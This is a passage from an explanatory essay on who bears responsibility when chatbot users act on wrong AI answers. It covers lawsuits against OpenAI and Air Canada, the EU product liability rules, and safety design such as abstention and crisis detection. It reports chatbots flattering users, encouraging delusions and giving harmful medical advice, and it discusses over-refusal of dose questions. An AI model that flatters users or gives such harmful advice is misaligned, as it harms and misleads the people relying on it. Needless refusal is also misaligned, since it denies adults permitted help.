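The misuse argument is stronger, because Adam did ask about things that the rules forbid. But in California, misuse is a complete defense to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to direct suicidal people to crisis lines, so it had foreseen that some users would raise the subject. Its later estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning makes it even harder to call such use unforeseeable. A jury might still reduce the damages for foreseeable misuse.

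OpenAI can use the 100 referrals to argue that the safeguard worked and that Adam chose to go on. The family can argue that a system that detected the danger 100 times should have ended the conversation or alerted someone. Causation may be OpenAI's best defence, because American courts traditionally treated suicide, with exceptions, as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death.

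Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told CNBC that OpenAI's response was disturbing and that the company "abjectly ignore[d]" the damaging facts in the complaint, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. He also objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to behave.

### No ruling yet on the main defence

In February 2026 the California court ordered judges to handle the Raine case together with similar ones. There were twelve at that point, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal reports that by 1 December 2026 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. No ruling so far has decided whether a user's awareness, misuse or agreement to the terms defeats a claim like the Raines'.

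In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida dismissed one claim but allowed most of the others to continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The remaining claims included defective design and failure to warn, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports, but the parties settled before the court decided them. At that early stage a judge asks only whether the alleged facts, if true, could support a claim, so the ruling does not show that such claims can win.

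In April 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, also refused to halt a suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI's argument concerned an overlapping state court case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so the ruling has no bearing on user fault.

The California court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product before it considers whether the risk was common knowledge. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict liability. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides, explains that a chatbot classed as a product would fall under a well-developed body of law that some call "highly punitive". If the court agreed with OpenAI, the families could still claim negligence, but they would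 have to prove that the company had failed to take reasonable care.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because the information in a book is not a product and publishers have no duty to check it. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. Chatbots are hard to classify under this reasoning because a user reads an answer about mushrooms as they would read a book, but the provider's software wrote it in response to their question.

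### Suits by states and by people who followed medical advice

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while its products caused harm, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also dispute OpenAI's portrayal of ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, citing examples such as encouragement of delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

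Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing what the company tells parents about ChatGPT's parental controls. Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states.

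One user's carelessness matters little in these suits, because a state that sues over misleading statements generally has to show what the company told the public and whether it was likely to mislead people. OpenAI can still use common knowledge to argue that nobody would be misled about reliability after reading "ChatGPT can make mistakes" under every conversation. But the states can ask why, if the disclaimer is accurate, the company described the product as reliable elsewhere. The tobacco companies had a similar problem, because they had reassured smokers about a danger that they later said everybody knew.

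Two private suits are closer to the original claim about responsibility because they involve users who allegedly followed wrong advice. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, which led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he sued in California. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped her stop taking her epilepsy medicine before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegation that stopping the drug contributed to her death.

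In such cases, OpenAI's terms on checking answers are directly relevant. A jury that believed the pastor might still find him partly at fault for not calling a doctor. If the chatbot advised him to see a doctor and he ignored it, his share of the blame would be large. If it gave him reasons not to see one, it would have discouraged the check that the terms require.

### An airline's chatbot in Canada

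A small Canadian case shows how a court may treat a user who had the means to check but didn't. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days after buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page on the same website, which stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for a refund, but Air Canada refused it.

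In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided that the airline had negligently given a customer false information through its website chatbot. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed to a page on the site with the correct information, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

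Moffatt won in full even though one click would have revealed the error, an easier check than most chatbot users have. But Moffatt's position was stronger than the tenant's in two ways. Air Canada was the authority on its own refunds, so relying on its website was reasonable, whereas OpenAI is not an authority on eviction deadlines. The decision also doesn't mention any warning that the chatbot might be wrong, and a company with a prominent disclaimer might have done better. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

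### The new European directive

The European Union has done more than American courts to settle these questions in advance. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and software used over the internet in that category. The argument about whether a chatbot is a product or a service, so important in San Francisco, should therefore matter much less in Europe.

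Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the group it is meant for. According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration or the predictable behaviour of children, and warnings cannot make a defective product safe. A provider could therefore hardly argue that a disclaimer alone is enough, or that it could not have expected users to stop checking the output.

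National courts may still reduce or remove the provider's liability when the user's own fault, such as carelessness, helped cause the damage. The directive doesn't define how much checking a chatbot user must do, so courts in different countries may reach different answers. But companies cannot exclude or limit their liability to the injured person by contract, so a term such as OpenAI's $100 cap would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

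Many chatbot errors fall outside the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not the purely financial loss of someone like the tenant or Moffatt. Its preamble also excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper was not liable for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A provider might argue that a chatbot's wrong medical answer is also just information. The injured user could reply that the software itself generates the answer, whereas a newspaper prints what a columnist wrote, so a dangerous answer is a defect in the software.

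Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Anyone harmed by a chatbot that was on the market before then will generally have to rely on the old 1985 directive or on other national law. Judgments under the new rules are therefore probably years away.

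## Who should bear responsibility when lapses are predictable?

A lapse occurs when someone who knows AI makes mistakes follows a wrong or harmful answer anyway. Responsibility for lapses is hard to assign because they are easy to predict across many users but almost impossible to predict in any single case. Courts have yet to settle most questions about who must pay, and a ruling would still leave open who should be responsible.

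According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that one user in 100,000 has a serious lapse each week. At this invented rate, there would be 12,000 serious lapses a week. An individual user would wait about 1,900 years, on average, to have one, and could reasonably ignore the risk. But OpenAI could not ignore it, because if the lapses were independent, the weekly total would be within 2% of 12,000 in about 19 weeks out of 20.

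Protecting users also takes up their time. A reminder that took each user five seconds a week would use about 1.7 million hours a week in total, the working week of roughly 42,000 full-time employees. If it prevented every lapse, it would take 139 hours of users' time per lapse prevented. If it prevented one in ten, which may be optimistic given the poor record of disclaimers, it would take about 1,400 hours. That might be worth spending to prevent a death or the loss of a home, but not to prevent a wasted afternoon.

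### The case for leaving the risk with users

The argument from autonomy is that adults may decide for themselves how much risk to take. According to a 1977 article on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, people can reach whatever level of injury risk they want by choosing suitable activities and goods. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine has decided that the convenience is worth the risk. But the article assumes that people judge their exposure accurately, which is hard for chatbot users because they count only the errors they notice.

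No one chooses a wrong answer for its own sake, either. A motorcyclist may enjoy the speed that makes riding dangerous, but the tenant with the eviction notice gains nothing from a wrong deadline, so a provider that corrects it doesn't override the tenant's preferences. Autonomy matters much more when a protection takes something away. A chatbot that refuses every question about doses, for example, denies informed adults a fallible answer that they might reasonably prefer to no answer.

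A more practical worry is that making providers pay for lapses could end free access. If OpenAI paid $10,000 for each of the 12,000 lapses, the bill would be $120 million a week, or 10 cents per user. At $1 million each, it would be $10 per user per week, which a free service probably couldn't survive. The people with the fewest alternatives would then lose the most, including those who ask a chatbot about their health because they can't afford a doctor. But they are also the least able to absorb a serious loss themselves, so this is a better argument for limiting what providers pay than for leaving users to bear all the losses.

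Careful users can also object that they would pay the 10 cents and sit through the reminder to protect other people. This is a fair objection to protections that slow everyone down, but a much weaker one to a more accurate chatbot, which saves careful users some checking. People are also bad at judging whether they are careful, and some careful users are careful because they have the knowledge to spot an error or the money to ask a professional.

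### Does protection make people careless?

Defenders of user responsibility sometimes argue that protecting people is self-defeating because people who feel safer take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety standards had saved no lives overall because drivers had become more aggressive in response. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on whether HIV prevention drugs encourage riskier sex, traces the idea to Peltzman and reports that later research proved his results wrong.

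Some experiments do support the idea. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted an eye tracker to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told participants that the headgear was only there to hold the device. Participants who wore the helmet took more risks in laboratory tasks, although a helmet could not have made the tasks safer.

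Studies of whether real cyclists and drivers take more risks when they have more protection show mixed results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews one study in which helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on. But any extra risk rarely seems to cancel the benefit of the protection. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, describes an analysis in which adjusting for possible risk compensation left helmets' protective effect almost unchanged.

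If a chatbot's accuracy rose from 97% to 99.5%, users might reasonably stop checking its answers altogether. It would then give 5 wrong answers in 1,000 instead of 30, so users would be worse off only if they had previously caught at least 26 of the 30. Few people are that careful, judging by how often participants accepted wrong answers from Theta, an invented assistant, though those questions were unusually hard.

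Compensation might make people careless in a different way, because they lose less from a mistake. The legal scholar Richard Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, notes that workers' compensation may have raised injury rates by making workers less careful, though the evidence on its overall effect is unclear. The danger seems greatest for losses that money can fully replace. A user who would otherwise check a refund deadline may not bother if the provider covers the loss, but few people would take a doubtful dose of medicine because somebody else would pay the hospital bill.

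### Who can prevent a lapse most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to assign responsibility without first deciding who was to blame. He saw the main purpose of accident law as reducing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, so the law should put the burden on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. The Federalist Society's *Best cost avoider* gives the example of a factory that pollutes the air near a house. If moving the household is the cheapest solution, the household is the best cost avoider, although it did nothing wrong. Many people find that result unjust, which is a reason not to read the test as a theory of blame.

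Providers can often prevent chatbot lapses with less effort than users can, because they can fix a problem once for everybody. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single design change can spare every user the effort of constant care. If each of OpenAI's users spends one minute a week checking answers, the total is 20 million hours a week. A team of 500 people working for a year would put in about 1 million hours. If their improvements let users safely cut their checking by just 1%, users would save 200,000 hours a week, matching the team's hours in five weeks. This estimate leaves out the cost of computing, and no team can guarantee such an improvement.

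*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reviews research that usually finds developers to be the least-cost avoiders, meaning the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators, who run the systems, can prevent less harm as the systems become more autonomous or as developers come to know more about them than operators do. That review concerns disasters, though, and a user can prevent a wrong date far more easily than a catastrophe. Catherine Sharkey argues for applying product liability to AI in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, she sees an advantage in the cheapest cost avoider test because it reduces the need to explain what happened inside an opaque system.

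The test still requires someone to compare costs that nobody has measured. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's objection that courts can't reliably identify who could have avoided the harm more cheaply when technology keeps changing. Rizzo preferred strict liability, which avoids the comparison. Applying it to chatbots would bring certainty but make providers pay for errors that users could have caught in seconds.

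Responsibility is also hard to assign because users and providers each have information the other lacks. The provider can measure how often its model gets legal deadlines wrong and can use the model's internal probabilities to help identify doubtful answers. The user knows whether a wrong answer could mean losing a bet or being evicted. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, asked which party is better placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it and then act on the result. With chatbots, that party may be the user or the provider, depending on the kind of lapse.

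| Lapse | Who is better placed to prevent it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer files an invented case | Lawyer | Knows that the case is going to court and can look it up in minutes |
| A tenant relies on a wrong appeal deadline | Provider | Can learn that deadlines vary by place and that its model confuses them |
| Weeks of flattery strengthen a delusion | Provider | Can study long conversations, while the user may take the flattery for objectivity |
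| Someone tricks the chatbot into helping with fraud | User | Need only refrain, while the provider faces an opponent who adapts |

The case for user responsibility is strongest in the last row. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding participating developers from tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm) when users' misuse causes the harm, while leaving consumer protection law in place. A person who sincerely believes a wrong answer hasn't misused anything, so the reasons for that shield don't apply to ordinary lapses.

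Providers also chose the design that users respond to. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that when developers decide how much supervision to expect from users, they change how the two share responsibility. But they can't shift responsibility just by announcing an expectation. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of developers' rules for users, finds that these policies often impose duties that users are ill-equipped to carry out. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) considers the extreme case of a chatbot that systematically defames a public figure. If the terms made users responsible for the chatbot's output, users would be liable for the defamation, which the paper calls absurd.

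A provider's duty to prevent foreseeable harm depends on whether it has a precaution that prevents enough harm to justify what users lose by it. Foreseeing the harm is not enough to create a duty, since a knife maker can forecast thousands of cut fingers a year but can't do much about them without making the knife useless. Users' own care still matters, and Katri Havu of the University of Helsinki and colleagues argue in a law and economics paper that as long as AI is not fully autonomous, liability rules should give everyone involved a reason to be careful.

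### Individual behaviour or the system around it?

Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, argue more broadly against relying on individuals. Both are behavioural scientists who spent years designing ways to help people make better choices and came to think that their field had taken a wrong turn. I-frame policies try to change how individuals behave within existing rules, while s-frame policies change the rules themselves. The warning "Check important info" is an i-frame policy, and a safety standard for chatbots would be an s-frame policy.

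One analysis covered 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that encourage better choices without forcing them. Across 23 million people, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70% of the difference. Published research on AI disclaimers may also overstate their effects if journals prefer studies in which something worked.

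Chater and Loewenstein worry even more that small measures weaken support for larger ones. In one set of experiments, learning of a possible nudge towards green energy reduced people's support for a carbon tax, and their support rose again once they heard how little the nudge would achieve. Companies can exploit this. Chater and Loewenstein's book *It's on You* (2026) gives the example of an American anti-litter advertisement in which an actor in Native American costume paddles a canoe through floating rubbish. Drinks and packaging companies had backed the campaign group behind it. Science Friday reprinted the example in *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*.

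Their critics replied in the same journal. The economist Richard Thaler (2023), in *Nudging is being framed*, rejected the distinction between the two frames as unhelpful and objected that Chater and Loewenstein ignored politics, since changing the system requires laws. He added that research on retirement saving, one of their main examples, had always been about the system. The philosopher Joseph Heath objected that they had overlooked paternalism. Carbon emissions harm other people, so a state may tax them without much controversy, but liberal states have reason to be cautious about interfering with what adults eat.

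Heath's distinction is useful here because a chatbot lapse usually harms the person who makes it, though some lapses hurt others, such as the clients of a lawyer who cites invented cases. When the harm falls only on the user, a rule against discussing medicines would be paternalistic in Heath's sense, but better accuracy would not be, because it gives users what they were already asking for.

In *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023), their reply to the critics, Chater and Loewenstein agreed that caution was necessary but pointed out that companies already design the settings in which people make supposedly free choices. They wanted democratic debate, with as little lobbying as possible, to set the balance between protection and freedom. They also quoted two other critics, Johnson and Dana, who warned that while poor nudging wastes resources, "poor regulation can lay waste to us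 all". New York's rule on reminding people that a companion chatbot is a machine could turn out to be a mild example of harmful regulation if the reminders make lonely users feel worse.

The critique fits chatbot disclaimers in part. A provider that rightly tells users to double-check can also benefit if the public comes to blame errors on careless users. But none of this research tested whether AI disclaimers reduce support for regulation, and many Americans in Li and colleagues' survey wanted users, companies and government all to act. Thaler's point about politics also has less force here than for climate policy, because a provider can change its own product without waiting for a law.

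### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

People who argue that users are responsible often assume, without saying so, that the provider must then be less responsible. People do seem to reason this way. Chater and Loewenstein cite research in which people who assigned more causal responsibility to one factor assigned less to others. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users respond to manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that many blamed the company, while others blamed the model or the user, and that disclaimers made it even less clear who was responsible.

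When a court divides a loss, the shares normally add up to 100%, so a larger share for the tenant means a smaller one for the provider. Punitive damages can be an exception. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998), which compares liability rules mathematically, includes punitive damages under which some parties may pay more than 100% of the cost of an accident.

A duty to prevent harm isn't divided among the people who share it. If a parent and a lifeguard both watch a child swim, the presence of one doesn't excuse the other from watching. Suppose that 100 tenants receive a wrong deadline, that half of them would check and catch the error, and that a safeguard at the provider would independently catch half of the errors. With both precautions, 25 errors get through. With only one, 50 do. The safeguard prevents 50 errors if no tenant checks and 25 if half of them do, so the tenants' care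 halves the safeguard's benefit but doesn't make it unnecessary.

The same calculation shows why predictable lapses increase the provider's duty. If only 10 of the 100 tenants would catch the error, the safeguard prevents 45 losses instead of 25. A provider that expects its users to be careless can't use their carelessness to justify doing less to prevent errors, though it can use it to argue for lower damages when a particular careless user sues. A court can rightly fine a lawyer for filing cases a chatbot invented, and the provider can still have a duty to make its chatbot invent fewer of them. The user can also be mostly at fault when the lapse was gross, such as acting on a chatbot's medical advice after it had said to call an ambulance.

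### The comparison with road safety

Road safety already works on both principles. A driver who falls asleep and hits another car is liable for the damage, and engineers still put up crash barriers and rumble strips because they know some drivers will fall asleep. Under Vision Zero, a policy the Swedish parliament adopted in 1997, road users must follow the rules, but when they fail to, the people who design and run the roads must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

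The comparison also shows that societies accept limits on adult freedom when a precaution works well and places little burden on people. *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom*, a paper on the ethics of mandates, notes that New Hampshire is the only American state without some form of seat belt law, and cites official figures that belts reduce the risk of death by 45%. No disclaimer under a chat window has a comparable record of preventing harm, so the success of seat belt laws is a poor argument for compulsory disclaimers.

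Chatbots differ from roads in ways that affect both sides of the argument:

- Drivers must pass a test, and police can take away their licences. Anybody can use a chatbot without training, so a provider has less reason to count on users' skill.
- A careless driver can kill a stranger, which justifies strict rules. Most chatbot lapses harm the user, so the case for compulsion is weaker.
- Crashes leave wreckage and police reports. A tenant who misses a deadline may never tell the provider, so the provider may be able to predict lapses in principle without knowing the actual number.
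- A crash barrier does nothing to drivers who stay on the road. A chatbot that refuses risky questions also turns away people who would have used the answer well.

Ownership also matters, because companies run chatbots and profit from their use, whereas governments run most roads. Posner argues that owners of private roads would set speed limits much as private golf clubs set safety rules for their members. That may be true where customers can see the danger. But users often don't notice a chatbot's errors, and participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the flattering version, so competition may reward the wrong design.

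### Children

The argument from autonomy assumes an adult who can understand and weigh a risk. Children are still developing that ability, and Chater and Loewenstein note that societies limit children's choices about school, alcohol and cigarettes with little controversy. General awareness is therefore a poor reason to hold a 13-year-old responsible for a lapse, even if the child can recite the disclaimer.

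Evidence from other risks also suggests that telling teenagers about a danger is not enough. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, a systematic review, found that awareness programmes had essentially no effect on the use of helmets or seat belts (ratios of 1.00 and 0.99, where 1 means no effect). Interventions to promote safe driving were followed by about 19% fewer road accidents. The evidence for all three outcomes was low quality, and the driving interventions also aimed to change young people's behaviour, so the review doesn't show that teenagers can't be taught to be safer.

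Parents share the duty, since OpenAI requires their permission for users under 18. But a parent can't read every message, and the parent's duty doesn't cancel the provider's. The main drawback of treating children differently is the loss of privacy and access, because a provider has to find out which users are children, which may mean asking adults to prove their age. Teenagers also have some claim to privacy and to asking questions they can't ask at home, and that claim grows as they get older.

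### People in crisis

Adults in crisis keep their rights, and most can still make most decisions. But the less able they are to act on a disclaimer, the weaker the case for holding them to it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* makes a good distinction about self-harm content. Making users responsible for it may be reasonable when someone sets out to spread it maliciously, but not when a vulnerable person asks a chatbot for help with hurting themselves.

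Protecting this group can also take far less of users' time for each lapse prevented. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would now mean 1.8 million people. Suppose that their rate of serious lapses is 100 times the average, or one in 1,000 a week. They would then account for 1,800 of the 12,000 weekly lapses. A five-second step shown only to them would take 2,500 hours a week. If it prevented one in ten of their lapses, it would take about 14 hours per lapse prevented, compared with 1,400 for a reminder shown to everyone.

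That figure assumes that the provider can tell who is in crisis, but it will sometimes miss people who are and flag people who aren't. Looking for signs of crisis also means monitoring intimate conversations, which can lead to privacy breaches, according to the study of use policies. How sure the provider needs to be should therefore depend on what it plans to do. Weak signs are enough to show someone a crisis line, since this does little harm if they were only quoting a song lyric. Alerting a relative or the police should require much stronger evidence, because it can expose a person to danger at home or teach them never to confide in anyone again.

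## What should companies do if they cannot count on users' caution?

Safety engineers faced this question in factories long before chatbots existed. They use a hierarchy of controls, which ranks measures that work without anyone's attention above measures that depend on it. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists five levels in order of preference: eliminating the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls such as guards, administrative controls such as training, and protective equipment. *Understanding the Hierarchy of Controls* (2011) explains that ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery, has a similar order for designers. They should make the machine inherently safe, then guard against the remaining dangers, and only then turn to information such as warnings and manuals.

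A guard that stops a press from closing on a hand protects even a tired worker, while a warning sign protects only workers who remember it. Ranking guards above warnings is based more on this kind of reasoning than on trials, so a good warning may still work better than a bad guard. The ranking also fits chatbots imperfectly, because the same process produces useful answers and wrong ones, and nobody knows how to remove only the wrong ones. Still, the ranking shows how much each measure depends on the user.

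| Measure | Place in the order | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers | Removes part of the hazard | Nothing |
| Declining to answer when unsure | Removes part of the hazard | Look elsewhere |
| Link to the exact passage in a source | Between a guard and a warning | Click and read |
| Friction before a risky step | Guard | Think |
| Crisis detection and hand-over | Guard | Accept the help |
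| Limit on very long conversations | Guard | Stop or start again |
| Disclaimer | Warning | Remember it, doubt the answer and check |

### Fewer wrong answers, and more "I don't know"

Companies can train a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but common tests discourage this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues, explains that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore scores higher, and developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess.

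OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its share of right answers was 2 percentage points lower, and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. The questions were deliberately hard, so a company could not expect such a favorable trade-off on everyday ones.

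Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, and basing the penalty for wrong answers on that threshold. If the threshold is t, each wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, or 9 points when t is 90%. A model that is 95% sure can then expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering. One that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it does better to decline and score 0.

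How readily a chatbot should decline to answer depends on how badly the user needs an answer. Suppose the tenant with the eviction notice would lose 300 minutes by acting on a wrong deadline, and 30 minutes by looking elsewhere if the chatbot declined. Declining is then better whenever the chance of error is above 10%. A tenant who has nowhere else to ask might lose 150 minutes without an answer, so the chatbot should decline only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. Using one cautious threshold for everyone would therefore hurt the people with the fewest alternatives. When the chatbot does decline to give a deadline, it can often still tell the tenant what it is sure of, for example that appeal deadlines can be very short and vary by place, and link to the court's own page.

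Making a chatbot more accurate on factual questions does not stop it from flattering users, so companies have to reduce flattery separately. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1 in automated conversations. In a harder test, it had the models continue real conversations that users had begun with older versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic did not select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It attributed Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback. Testers sometimes found the pushback excessive, so companies that reduce flattery may have to accept a less likeable chatbot.

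### Quicker checks

Someone in a hurry is more likely to check an answer if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A tenant asking about an appeal deadline would need to know the law to judge a long explanation, but could easily check the answer with a link that opens the court's rules at the right sentence.

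Faster checks are worthwhile more often. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time and a check takes 3 minutes, checking is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than 100 minutes. A good link that cuts the check to 20 seconds lowers that threshold to about 11 minutes.

Links still depend on users clicking them, though, and most of the participants Kim and colleagues offered them to never did. A company can instead run the check itself. In 2023 Google gave its chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, a button that searched the web for support for its statements. The button highlighted statements in green if it found similar pages, and in orange if it found conflicting pages or none. When Google opened the chatbot to teenagers that November, it said the check would run automatically the first time a teenager asked a factual question. Running it every time would take more computing and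 slow the answers down, and a web search can find another page with the same mistake.

### Friction at high-stakes moments

Friction is a step a company adds to make the user pause, think or check. Researchers have mostly studied a strong form called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

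In the best-known test with AI, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in pictured meals to cut the carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Participants who had to decide before seeing the suggestion, ask for it, or wait for it followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw it with an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others.

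Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly on people who don't enjoy mental effort. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites evidence that forcing can make people rely on AI more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. According to *AI Watchdog*, nobody had yet tested forcing as a defence against manipulation over a long conversation.

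Friction that works by making people think probably works least well on those who are tired or upset, although these studies did not test that. It also wastes time on trivial questions. A 15-second pause before each of 1,000 answers takes more than four hours, while pausing only before the 20 that concern doses, legal deadlines or large payments takes five minutes. A pause is most useful if it also improves the answer. If the chatbot asks the tenant where they live and what date is on the notice, it is more likely to give the right deadline, even if the tenant is no more careful.

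### Detecting a crisis and handing over to people

Anthropic uses a classifier, a small AI model, to scan conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner offers a chat with a trained person, a helpline or local services. The company ThroughLine supplies these options for more than 170 countries. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, and Anthropic's published protocol covers people who ask how to help someone else.

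Anthropic measured how often its models responded appropriately in three kinds of test about suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One message that shows clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Conversation with several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 91% |

Anthropic designed and graded these tests itself, and has since released newer models. Opus 4.5 failed ten times as often in conversations as on single messages, though the tests also differed in other ways. It refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on the subject, so a safeguard doesn't have to stop a chatbot from discussing suicide prevention.

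OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 complied with its guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. The mental health experts who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Some disputes about whether a safeguard worked therefore arise because people disagree about what a good reply is.

A person in crisis who is given a phone number still has to decide to call it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that tries to go further by letting adult users name another adult the company may alert. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then check the case before any message goes out, and they aim to do so within an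 hour. The message gives the general reason for concern without quoting the chat.

Human review reduces false alarms but would be hard to extend to everyone. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.8 million users a week who may show signs of suicidal planning or intent would take 150,000 hours, the work of 3,750 full-time staff. OpenAI's small team can manage because the feature covers only people who have set it up and only cases that look serious.

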